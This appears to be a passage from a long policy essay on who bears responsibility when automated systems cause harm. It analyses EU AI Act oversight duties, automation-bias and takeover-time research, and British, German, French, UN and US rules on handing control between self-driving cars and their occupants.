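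*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denies that responsibility gaps exist, arguing that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made its operation possible. In their 2024 article, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that a reason to do something implies that doing it is possible. There cannot, then, be a harm for which blame is fitting but impossible to attribute.

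The argument works only against people who define a responsibility gap in that way. Johannes Himmelreich instead defines it as a case where a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would have been. This definition contains no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that the comparison with a human is the wrong one. That may be a good reason not to worry about such cases, but it does not show that they cannot occur.

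Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account of indirect blame is more useful. In their example, safety officers and managers at an industrial plant have failed to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine malfunctions and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because safety measures were not their job, but the officers and managers do not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject the fear that people could use machines to escape blame, since anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so. This is true morally, but a company can still benefit if nobody outside it can prove who made the decision.

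Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, where a machine has less control than it should have, or than it should imitate if it cannot respond to moral reasons itself. How much control is required depends on the risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because driving drunk exposes people to an unacceptable risk, but a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes has none. They think society may reasonably demand more of machines than of people, since some human failings are hard to remove and a machine need not share them.

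Those who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps. They can make the machine more capable, give its operators meaningful control, add safety barriers, or restrict its use, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. A control gap can exist without causing an accident, so a carmaker may breach this duty before anyone is hurt, like the owner who sends a ship out with dirty cameras.

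The weak point in the argument is the step from a control gap to fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a machine's control gap must result from a failure by the people behind it, but they also say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was morally acceptable. These claims are nearly circular, because an investigator would have to know who was at fault before identifying the control gap that is supposed to establish fault. A regulator could avoid this by setting the acceptable risk in advance and asking separately whether the maker took reasonable care to stay within it.

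Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a mismatch between who has control and who should have it. This seems better than denying that gaps exist, because the two problems need different remedies. Better crash records, for example, would help only with the first.

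### Keeping responsibility within ability

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, reached a similar concern from engineering. They wanted designers to keep four things in balance: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability here also includes having the right tools, and authority, meaning what a person or machine is allowed to do, is close to formal control. Their rule can be written as:

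responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be responsible for more than they are allowed to control, and they should not have authority over more than they are able to control. Whoever has more control should carry more responsibility. The extreme violation would be for a car to do all the driving while the person in it keeps all the responsibility.

Flemisch and colleagues broke their own rule when they designed an experimental car. In an emergency, the car could take over because the driver would react too slowly, but the driver kept the authority to override it. The engineers accepted this mismatch because the law required drivers to have the power to override the automation at all times, including in emergencies, when they were least able to use it.

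In the fire-engine crash, the person in the driver's seat had authority over the brakes throughout. But what they were able to do depended on the car's design, and so does what the rule allows others to hold them responsible for.

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road. If they look away until it is too late to stop, it makes more sense to measure their ability to prevent the crash from the point at which they could still have chosen to look up. Applying the control requirement strictly to the last second would excuse them completely, which can't be right, for the same reason that being drunk does not excuse a drunk driver. The manufacturer may also share responsibility if the car's design made it unrealistic to expect anyone to keep watching.

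At Level 3, if the car never prompted the person to take over and had no obvious fault, they had the authority to brake but no reason to think it necessary. The maker should then be responsible for detecting the fire engine. If the car instead gave a warning two seconds before the impact, and the person needed longer than that to look up, understand the situation and brake, holding them fully responsible from the moment of the warning would break the rule. At Level 4 they were a passenger, even with a brake pedal within reach.

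The maker was best able to prevent the crash before the car was sold. Even if no available sensor could reliably have detected a stationary fire engine in those conditions, the maker could have stopped the feature from working in them or decided not to sell it. It is harder to decide whether other contributors had control. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes control as influence strong enough to keep a situation the way the controller prefers. By that standard, a stranger whose recorded journeys helped to train the car had some influence on the crash but no control over it.

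The rule is most convincing for duties and blame, because it is unfair to order someone to do what they cannot do, or to condemn them for not having done it. It is less convincing for compensation, because a carmaker that pays under a strict liability law is not necessarily being accused of wrongdoing.

### The choice for a lawmaker

The law already requires different amounts of control for different kinds of liability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while tort and strict liability require only fairly simple causal control. Vicarious liability may not require even that. They warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control can be unfair, and that courts may find such responsibility difficult to enforce.

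Lawmakers also risk treating the problem as solved once they have decided who must pay. The philosopher Christian List has proposed allowing autonomous machines into high-stakes settings only if the machines, or at least their legal representatives, can bear responsibility for what the machines do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this might settle who is responsible for a harm but would not reduce the shortfall in control. A lawmaker who adopted List's proposal would therefore need to impose a separate duty to keep the machine under control.

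This leaves open whether the law may make somebody liable to compensate the firefighter even if they could not have prevented the crash. If liability requires that control, the firefighter may have to prove who had it from records that only the carmaker can read. Otherwise, lawmakers can decide in advance who pays, but they will need a reason other than control for choosing the carmaker, the car's owner or the person in the driving seat.

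## Writing a duty of oversight that a person can carry out

Making the carmaker compensate the firefighter would not oblige anyone to prevent the next crash. That takes a forward-looking duty, and whoever bears it must be able to carry it out. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains one of the most detailed attempts at such a duty. It requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education.

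The Act divides most of the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which is generally the organisation that uses it. A firm that buys software to rank job applicants is a deployer, and the overseer might be a recruiter on its staff who checks the rankings.

The motorway car falls mostly outside these rules because the EU regulates cars, aircraft and marine equipment through separate safety laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in such products, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Driving is still relevant because researchers have measured human supervision of machines especially closely in cars.

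### What the provider must build

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If recruiters predictably accept the top ten names without opening the applications, the provider arguably has to plan for that.

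The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, the system must reach the deployer in a form that lets the overseer do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a recruiter | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the software undervalues people with career breaks | How much understanding is enough |
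| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Remember that a high rank is easy to accept unread | Whether awareness changes what people do |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "80" is a probability or a score | How the provider should check this |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | Interview someone whom the software rejected | When the overseer should do so |
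| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt a batch of rejection letters | How quickly the stop has to work |

Oversight must also match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The Act does not set a scale for any of these, so they are matters of judgement. Software that suggests a shortlist may make the same errors as software that sends out rejections by itself, but the second kind needs an extra safeguard, probably a pause before each rejection goes out. Context matters because a recruiter can read every application when ten arrive each week but not when three thousand do.

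A drafter could make this matching more precise by writing conditional rules. Calvert describes a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini for autonomous weapons, in which the "if" part of a rule sets out what the system is doing, where and how, and the "then" part names the human action required. A rule for hiring might be that if the software would reject someone without an interview, then a recruiter must read the application first. Amoroso and Tamburrini also distinguish keeping a machine within preset limits from having people watch it constantly. Preset limits are often better when events move too fast for a supervisor to react.

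Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. But if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

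### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties to monitor the system, keep the logs the deployer controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

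Article 26 rightly requires both competence and authority, which correspond to the distinction between ability and formal control. Neither article mentions how much time overseers need or how many cases one person may handle. "Necessary support" could be read to cover workload, but an employer could also read it as requiring only a help desk. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

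Before the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change the separate requirement in Article 26 for competent overseers, so a firm does not necessarily meet it by offering everyone an optional online course.

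Appointing an overseer does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk, as the Commission confirmed in draft guidelines from May 2026 (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The same article lists ways a deployer can become a provider, such as putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system or building an agent to sift CVs. The firm then takes on the design duties as well. Under the amended Act, the original provider must give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

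### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for hiring software and similar systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, to the extent that the Act applies to it.

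One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to have complied with the law. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles.

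The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will apply to a system on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private firm that installs ranking software in November 2027 and does not change its design could keep using it indefinitely without either article applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

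### The overseer, the employer or the designer

Neither article places a duty on the recruiter personally. The provider must make oversight possible, the deployer must appoint someone capable of it, and the recruiter's obligations come from an employment contract or other law. Some lawmakers have placed a duty on the individual, like the US states that required a licensed driver to be ready to take over an automated car.

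There are good reasons to place some of the duty on the overseer. Of the three, only the recruiter sees each application, and a recruiter who understands a clear warning and ignores it has made a choice that neither the employer nor the designer could have made for them. But a duty to "oversee effectively" would also make the recruiter answerable for the design of the screen, the number of staff and the deadlines, none of which the recruiter can change.

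The employer decides how many cases each overseer handles, what training they get and whether managers punish them for slowing things down. It can also stop using the system. Usually it cannot discover on its own that the software undervalues career breaks, because the designer holds the test results. The designer also determines what the screen shows and whether a stop button works, but has little say over what happens in the employer's office.

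Calvert criticises a framework for autonomous weapons that considers only the operator, since many other people can influence the weapon. The same criticism applies to oversight of hiring software. Flemisch and colleagues proposed that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. On that view, each part of the duty belongs with whoever can change the conditions it depends on. The employer is responsible for workload, the designer for warnings and a way to stop the software, and the recruiter for paying honest attention to the case on the screen.

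The AI Act comes fairly close to this division, which seems better than putting everything on one person. Its weak point is the boundary between provider and deployer. A provider may instruct deployers to review every rejection, an employer may allow only twenty seconds for each one, and both can claim to have done their part. The provider could prevent this by stating a minimum review time in its instructions, which the deployer would have to follow.

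### How long people take to resume control

Whether such duties are realistic depends partly on how quickly people can act. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) count perceiving the problem, choosing a response and carrying it out as parts of a driver's ability, and each of these takes time.

The broadest evidence on how quickly drivers take over comes from *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies. Most of the studies measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event to the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. This time averaged about 2.7 seconds across more than 500 experimental conditions, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded more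 slowly when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent or the request came as a sound or vibration.

A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 650 metres in 20. The overall average is a poor basis for a legal duty because a deadline set there would, roughly speaking, be too short for a large share of competent drivers. A drafter should start from the slower drivers whom the law still allows to drive. Many participants also knew that the experiment was about taking over, so drivers after months of uneventful trips may well be slower.

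A driver may also respond before regaining full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after resuming control. A duty to "take over on request" could mean touching the wheel, steering safely or understanding the traffic, and these take very different amounts of time.

Some warnings arrive too late for any of these. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a fatal 2018 crash in which a test car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before hitting a pedestrian.

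### Attention over a long shift

Takeover times usually apply when the system prompts the overseer, but overseers often have to notice a fault without a prompt. The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on this problem, which he studied for Britain's Royal Air Force because its radar operators were missing submarines. In the experiment, which he reported in 1948, people watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face for two hours. They had to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

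*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a similar decline. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car and only had to watch for hazards. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They also found the work demanding and stressful, which suggests that they were not simply being lazy.

Neither task closely resembles reading job applications, which is more varied and active work. The results apply best to long periods of watching a system that rarely fails. They also imply that a more reliable system can be harder to supervise, because the overseer gets less practice and has less reason to expect a fault.

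A duty to "remain attentive at all times" is therefore partly impossible to keep. Beckers and colleagues distinguish deliberate distractions, such as using the car's entertainment system, from mind-wandering during monotonous driving. A rule can forbid deliberate distractions, but forbidding mind-wandering is futile, and whoever plans the shifts may be best placed to reduce it. Mackworth found that half-hour breaks between half-hour watches largely prevented the decline, and an employer can schedule such breaks.

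### Overseers who accept wrong advice

An overseer who is paying attention may still trust the machine too much. Researchers call this automation bias, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made some suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

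Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. A hospital that appointed its best radiologist as overseer would probably meet the competence requirement in Article 26, but it could still miss many of the machine's errors.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic advice from a chatbot to 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group whose advice contained none. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. But it gives little support to the idea that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it.

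### Recruiters and lenders working with biased software

The closest test of the hiring example comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group decided unaided, another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

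The applicants were real people who had earlier solved timed arithmetic problems or played a lending game. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided unaided favoured women and Germans. Those who used the generic AI discriminated against women, and Italians also did worse. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, but the nationality bias remained.

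Participants often disregarded the software, so these results are not a case of automation bias. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants had "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice. People can evidently distrust a system and still let it change whom they hire. An employer that counts how often its recruiters override the software would therefore learn little about whether they are correcting the software's bias.

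The experiment probably underestimates what good oversight could do. Participants were paid for picking strong performers, had no duty to prevent discrimination, and were not told when they should override the AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees asked for that guidance and said they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. A rule that makes the recruiter personally responsible for fairness while the employer rewards speed would put the recruiter in a difficult position.

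The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, wants to move away from relying on individual overseers. Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends measures that are mostly the employer's job: guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

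The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor design. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from various governments and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can reassure the public by pointing to the human overseer, who can then take the blame when the algorithm fails.

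Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight, before the public and its representatives review the plan. His claim that oversight policies legitimise governments' use of algorithms is an interpretation, and reviewing the policy texts cannot show how often this happens. His doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms appear better supported, given the experiments on attention and automation bias.

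Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful. They argue that oversight can reduce risk if the overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power over the system and its effects
- access to the relevant information about the situation
- self-control, meaning the ability to act on their own decisions
- intentions that fit the role

A recruiter who can withhold a rejection, can see why the software proposed it, is rested enough to think, and wants to treat applicants fairly is far better placed to oversee the software than one who clicks "approve" at the end of a ten-hour day. The radiologists in the mammography study presumably had self-control and good intentions, but they had no reliable way to tell which suggestions were wrong.

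The conditions also help to identify what the AI Act covers poorly. Its two articles cover causal power and information in some detail. They address self-control mainly through awareness of automation bias and do not mention fatigue or workload. They barely address intentions, although an employer's targets and bonuses can easily give an overseer the wrong ones.

Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it first appears. If overseers can meet the four conditions, a good system should be able to supply the evidence Green demands. If they cannot, because events move too fast or nobody can recognise the errors, adding a person would only make the system look safer. It is more useful to debate who must prove whether overseers can meet the conditions.

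Deployers may currently have little evidence that they meet this duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists but not that anyone would press it in time, so the experiment seems worth the cost where life or liberty is at risk. A cheaper alternative for many employers would be to plant known errors in ordinary work and record how many the overseers catch.

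### Three questions for a draft duty

A drafter can check most oversight duties by asking what the person must notice, how much time they have, and what power they have to act. A common first draft might read, "A trained recruiter shall oversee the system and intervene where necessary," which does not specify any of these.

The duty should require the recruiter to notice only what a person can see from the information on the screen, such as that the software has marked an applicant down for a two-year career break. A duty to notice "discrimination" is too broad, because bias in a ranking often shows up only across hundreds of decisions. The employer should use its records to detect that pattern.

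The time available has to cover every step before the harm becomes hard to reverse:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time until the harm

The figures on the left should be those of a slow but competent overseer on an ordinary day. If the software proposes 300 rejections and the recruiter has two hours to review them, each gets 24 seconds. If a careful review takes four minutes, the whole batch needs 20 hours. The employer then has to find more reviewers, let the software reject fewer people or stop using it for rejections, because telling the recruiter to be more careful would not give them more time.

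Power to act means that the system carries out the person's decision and the employer does not punish the person for intervening. The redrafted duty might require the recruiter to read each application before a rejection goes out and to withhold the rejection if the software has penalised a career break. The employer would have to allow at least four minutes for each application and could not set targets that discourage overrides. The provider would have to make the software hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it. Each of the three would have a separate clause with a duty they can meet, and a court could later consider each breach separately.

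The same questions are harder to answer for the motorway car. Suppose the fire engine comes into view 200 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, and the car needs about 80 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. The person then has about 3.6 seconds to see the fire engine, realise that the car is not slowing down and press the pedal. Someone who responds in the average 2.7 seconds would stop in time, but someone who needs five seconds would not. If the car gives no warning, a duty to take over is realistic only for a person who was already watching the road.

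## Assigning responsibility while control changes hands

If a car does warn the person in the seat, it is harder to decide who is responsible for the seconds that follow. Those seconds are a handover, the period in which control passes from a system to a person or back.

In a handover, the person regains authority over the car before they regain the ability to drive it properly. They could press the brake all along, and once the warning sounds, the manufacturer can say that braking is now their job. But the takeover experiments found that their understanding of the traffic returns more slowly. The system may also be performing poorly at that point, since reaching its limits is a common reason for the warning. For a few seconds there may be nobody able to drive properly, so a law that always treats one party as the driver will sometimes hold someone responsible for driving when they can't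 do it.

The maker also controls when the warning sounds. If responsibility passed to the person at that moment, a maker could escape blame for many crashes by having the car sound the warning just before impact. But a rule that kept the maker responsible until the person touched the wheel would let someone ignore warnings for ten minutes at no legal risk. Lawmakers therefore tend to give the person some time to take over, but they differ on how much and on what happens when it runs out.

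### The British user-in-charge

Britain has some of the most detailed rules on who is responsible when control changes hands. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A Level 2 feature fails this test however well it drives because it depends on somebody watching, so its user remains an ordinary driver.

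Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is the person who is in a position to take control of the car but is not controlling it while an authorised feature is driving. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, so they commit no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. In other respects they still count as the driver. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can be convicted.

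The immunity has several other limits. It does not apply if:

- the user-in-charge leaves the car where it has stopped or parked illegally
- the car enters a toll road without payment
- the user-in-charge tampers with the car so that the feature runs outside its authorised places or conditions, or knows that someone else has done so
- the car has demanded that the user-in-charge take over, and the time allowed for this has ended.

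It is also a new offence to use a self-driving car that is in a dangerous state, if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when switching the feature on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car's dangerous state kills someone.

### The demand to take over

The Act calls the request a "transition demand" and the time allowed for responding the "transition period". The transport secretary must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand, and that the period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The Act does not specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout the period, signal when it ends, and deal safely with a failure to respond.

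The last of these requirements affects the person's liability as well as the car's design. The immunity normally ends with the transition period, but it continues if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the missed handover. Someone who sleeps through a demand to take control may therefore keep the immunity if the car then drives into a wall instead of stopping.

If a user-in-charge loses the immunity, prosecutors still have to prove an offence. The Act specifies that treating the user-in-charge as the driver does not mean attributing the car's behaviour to them.

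The Act also protects people who do respond. A person who grabs the wheel a second before a crash is no longer a user-in-charge, but remains immune if the offence results from something the car did earlier and not also from careless driving after taking over. The standard is what a careful and competent driver would have done in the circumstances, which presumably include how little time the person had to react.

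This may be difficult to prove. The accused must show that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they rely on the car's failure to handle a missed handover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence is probably in the car's data. The Act allows regulations requiring the company to share information with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, but it does not expressly give the accused driver a right to that information.

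### What the company answers for

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. This duty requires the company to maintain control, mostly indirectly.

If the car breaks a traffic rule, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent similar violations or to compensate road users for the resulting loss. The secretary can also suspend the car's authorisation. But the company does not become liable for the driving offence. A crash that would have led to a human driver's conviction for careless driving may therefore lead to no driving conviction, although general offences such as corporate manslaughter still apply.

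The Act reserves its criminal penalties for companies that mislead the regulator. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information it was required to provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. The person it nominated as responsible for that information can also be convicted, as can a senior manager who consented to the offence. The maximum sentence is normally five years. A separate offence carries up to 14 years and applies when the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Punishing concealment of a danger more readily than the danger itself seems reasonable for a technology that will sometimes fail despite good engineering.

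### The Act in late 2026

The immunity is not yet available, because the transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft in September 2026. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supported the draft but asked for clearer definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Until a statement takes effect, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge, and a person who lets a car steer itself should expect the law to treat them as its driver. The government has been aiming to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

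Driverless taxis may arrive sooner under a separate permit scheme. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that companies were testing cars in the capital and hoped to launch passenger services before the end of the year. They need a government permit, which requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The permit does not make a passenger a user-in-charge.

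### Germany's drivers and technical supervisors

The European Union has regulated automated cars more thoroughly than the people in them. Gless and Ligeti (2023) argue in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* that the EU's technical standards leave a gap on criminal liability, which national laws have to fill.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the road while an automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system prompts them, or when they should recognize from obvious circumstances that it is no longer operating under the conditions it was designed for. The person who switches the system on legally remains the driver.

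The duty to notice obvious circumstances makes German law stricter than the British Act. If a tyre bursts and the system issues no prompt, a British user-in-charge can wait for a demand without losing immunity, whereas a German driver has to act. It is hard to say how much a person absorbed in a film ought to notice, and the German statute does not define "undue delay" in seconds, so courts will have to decide both points after a crash. They should have good evidence, because the law requires the car to record the time and place whenever control changes hands or the system prompts the driver.

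A 2021 amendment covered driverless cars, which may operate only in approved areas. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. Their duties begin when the car signals a problem, and if they do not respond, the car must stop safely on its own.

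This arrangement largely avoids the handover problem, because the car is stationary or coming to a stop when the supervisor makes a decision. Nobody has to regain an understanding of fast traffic within seconds. The 2017 driver has a harder job, with a vaguer deadline, while supposedly free to do something else.

### The French manufacturer

France went further than Britain in transferring criminal liability. Under a 2021 ordinance that took effect in September 2022, the driver is not criminally liable for offences resulting from the car's manoeuvres while an automated system is driving under its conditions of use. The manufacturer can be convicted of involuntary manslaughter or injury if the car kills or injures someone during that time and the prosecution proves fault. The manufacturer also pays the fines for minor traffic violations.

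The driver must remain fit and able to respond to a takeover request. Their liability returns when they take control or when the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

The French rule leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than the British one when a car kills someone and the company has told the regulator the truth. But it may be less effective than it appears, because prosecutors still have to find fault within a large organisation, and if everyone there took reasonable care, the manufacturer should be acquitted.

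Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compared the French and British models with a proposal from Singapore and found that all three draw bright lines between liability and immunity. They recommend training and licensing users, and testing transition demands to check that people can regain control. The testing matters more here because a bright line sets when people become responsible, but only experiments can show whether they will be able to drive by then.

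### What the UN rules settle

UN Regulation No. 157, a technical standard that countries use to approve automated lane-keeping systems for motorways, originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop.

After a transition demand, the car has to keep driving. If the driver does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing this, but may begin at once after a severe failure. The car must also respond by itself to an imminent collision, and must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle in its lane.

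*Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, a 2023 Jurist commentary by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, describes the ten seconds as a grace period after which the driver is expected to take control. The regulation specifies how long the car must cope, not when the driver becomes liable, so a country could approve a car under it and still prosecute the driver for a crash four seconds after the demand to take over. The standard is still sensible evidence of how much time a driver can fairly expect.

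The UN's forum for vehicle rules was due to consider a draft global regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft covers far more than motorway lane-keeping. It would require makers to present a structured, evidence-based argument that their system is safe, maintain an audited process for managing safety, and monitor and report on their cars once they are in use. These are forward-looking duties of indirect control. Like Regulation No. 157, the draft would leave liability for crashes to national law.

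### Widen and Koopman's four modes

The United States has no dedicated federal statute on liability for self-driving cars. In *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a late takeover request could expose both the maker and the driver to liability, and reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of this risk. Widen and Koopman write in Jurist that a maker's description of a feature does not bind a criminal court. A court could hold the user of a Level 3 car responsible for a crash that happened while they were watching a video, even though the car's design allowed them to watch.

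*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) contains a draft statute for American states to settle such questions in civil law. The statute creates a legal fiction, the "Computer Driver", which is negligent if it drives with less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer is liable for that negligence. Someone hit by a car that ran a red light could then sue as if a human had been driving, without hiring experts to find the fault in the car's software. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) wants to reserve product liability for its more usual role.

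The statute replaces the SAE levels with four modes, which Koopman explains in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*.

| Mode | When it applies | Who owes other road users a duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A company is trying out a system that may still have defects, with a qualified test driver | The manufacturer |
| Autonomous | The car needs no human attention to drive | The manufacturer |
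| Supervisory | The car does the steering but relies on a person to help | The manufacturer, until the duty transfers to the person |
| Conventional | The person steers, perhaps with cruise control or emergency braking | The person |

Supervisory mode covers both Level 2 and Level 3, which is the most radical part of the proposal. Under existing American practice, the driver of a Level 2 car is always responsible. Widen and Koopman would give the duty of care to the manufacturer as soon as the car takes over sustained steering. Koopman's reason, given in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), is that people are known to lose attention once they no longer have to steer.

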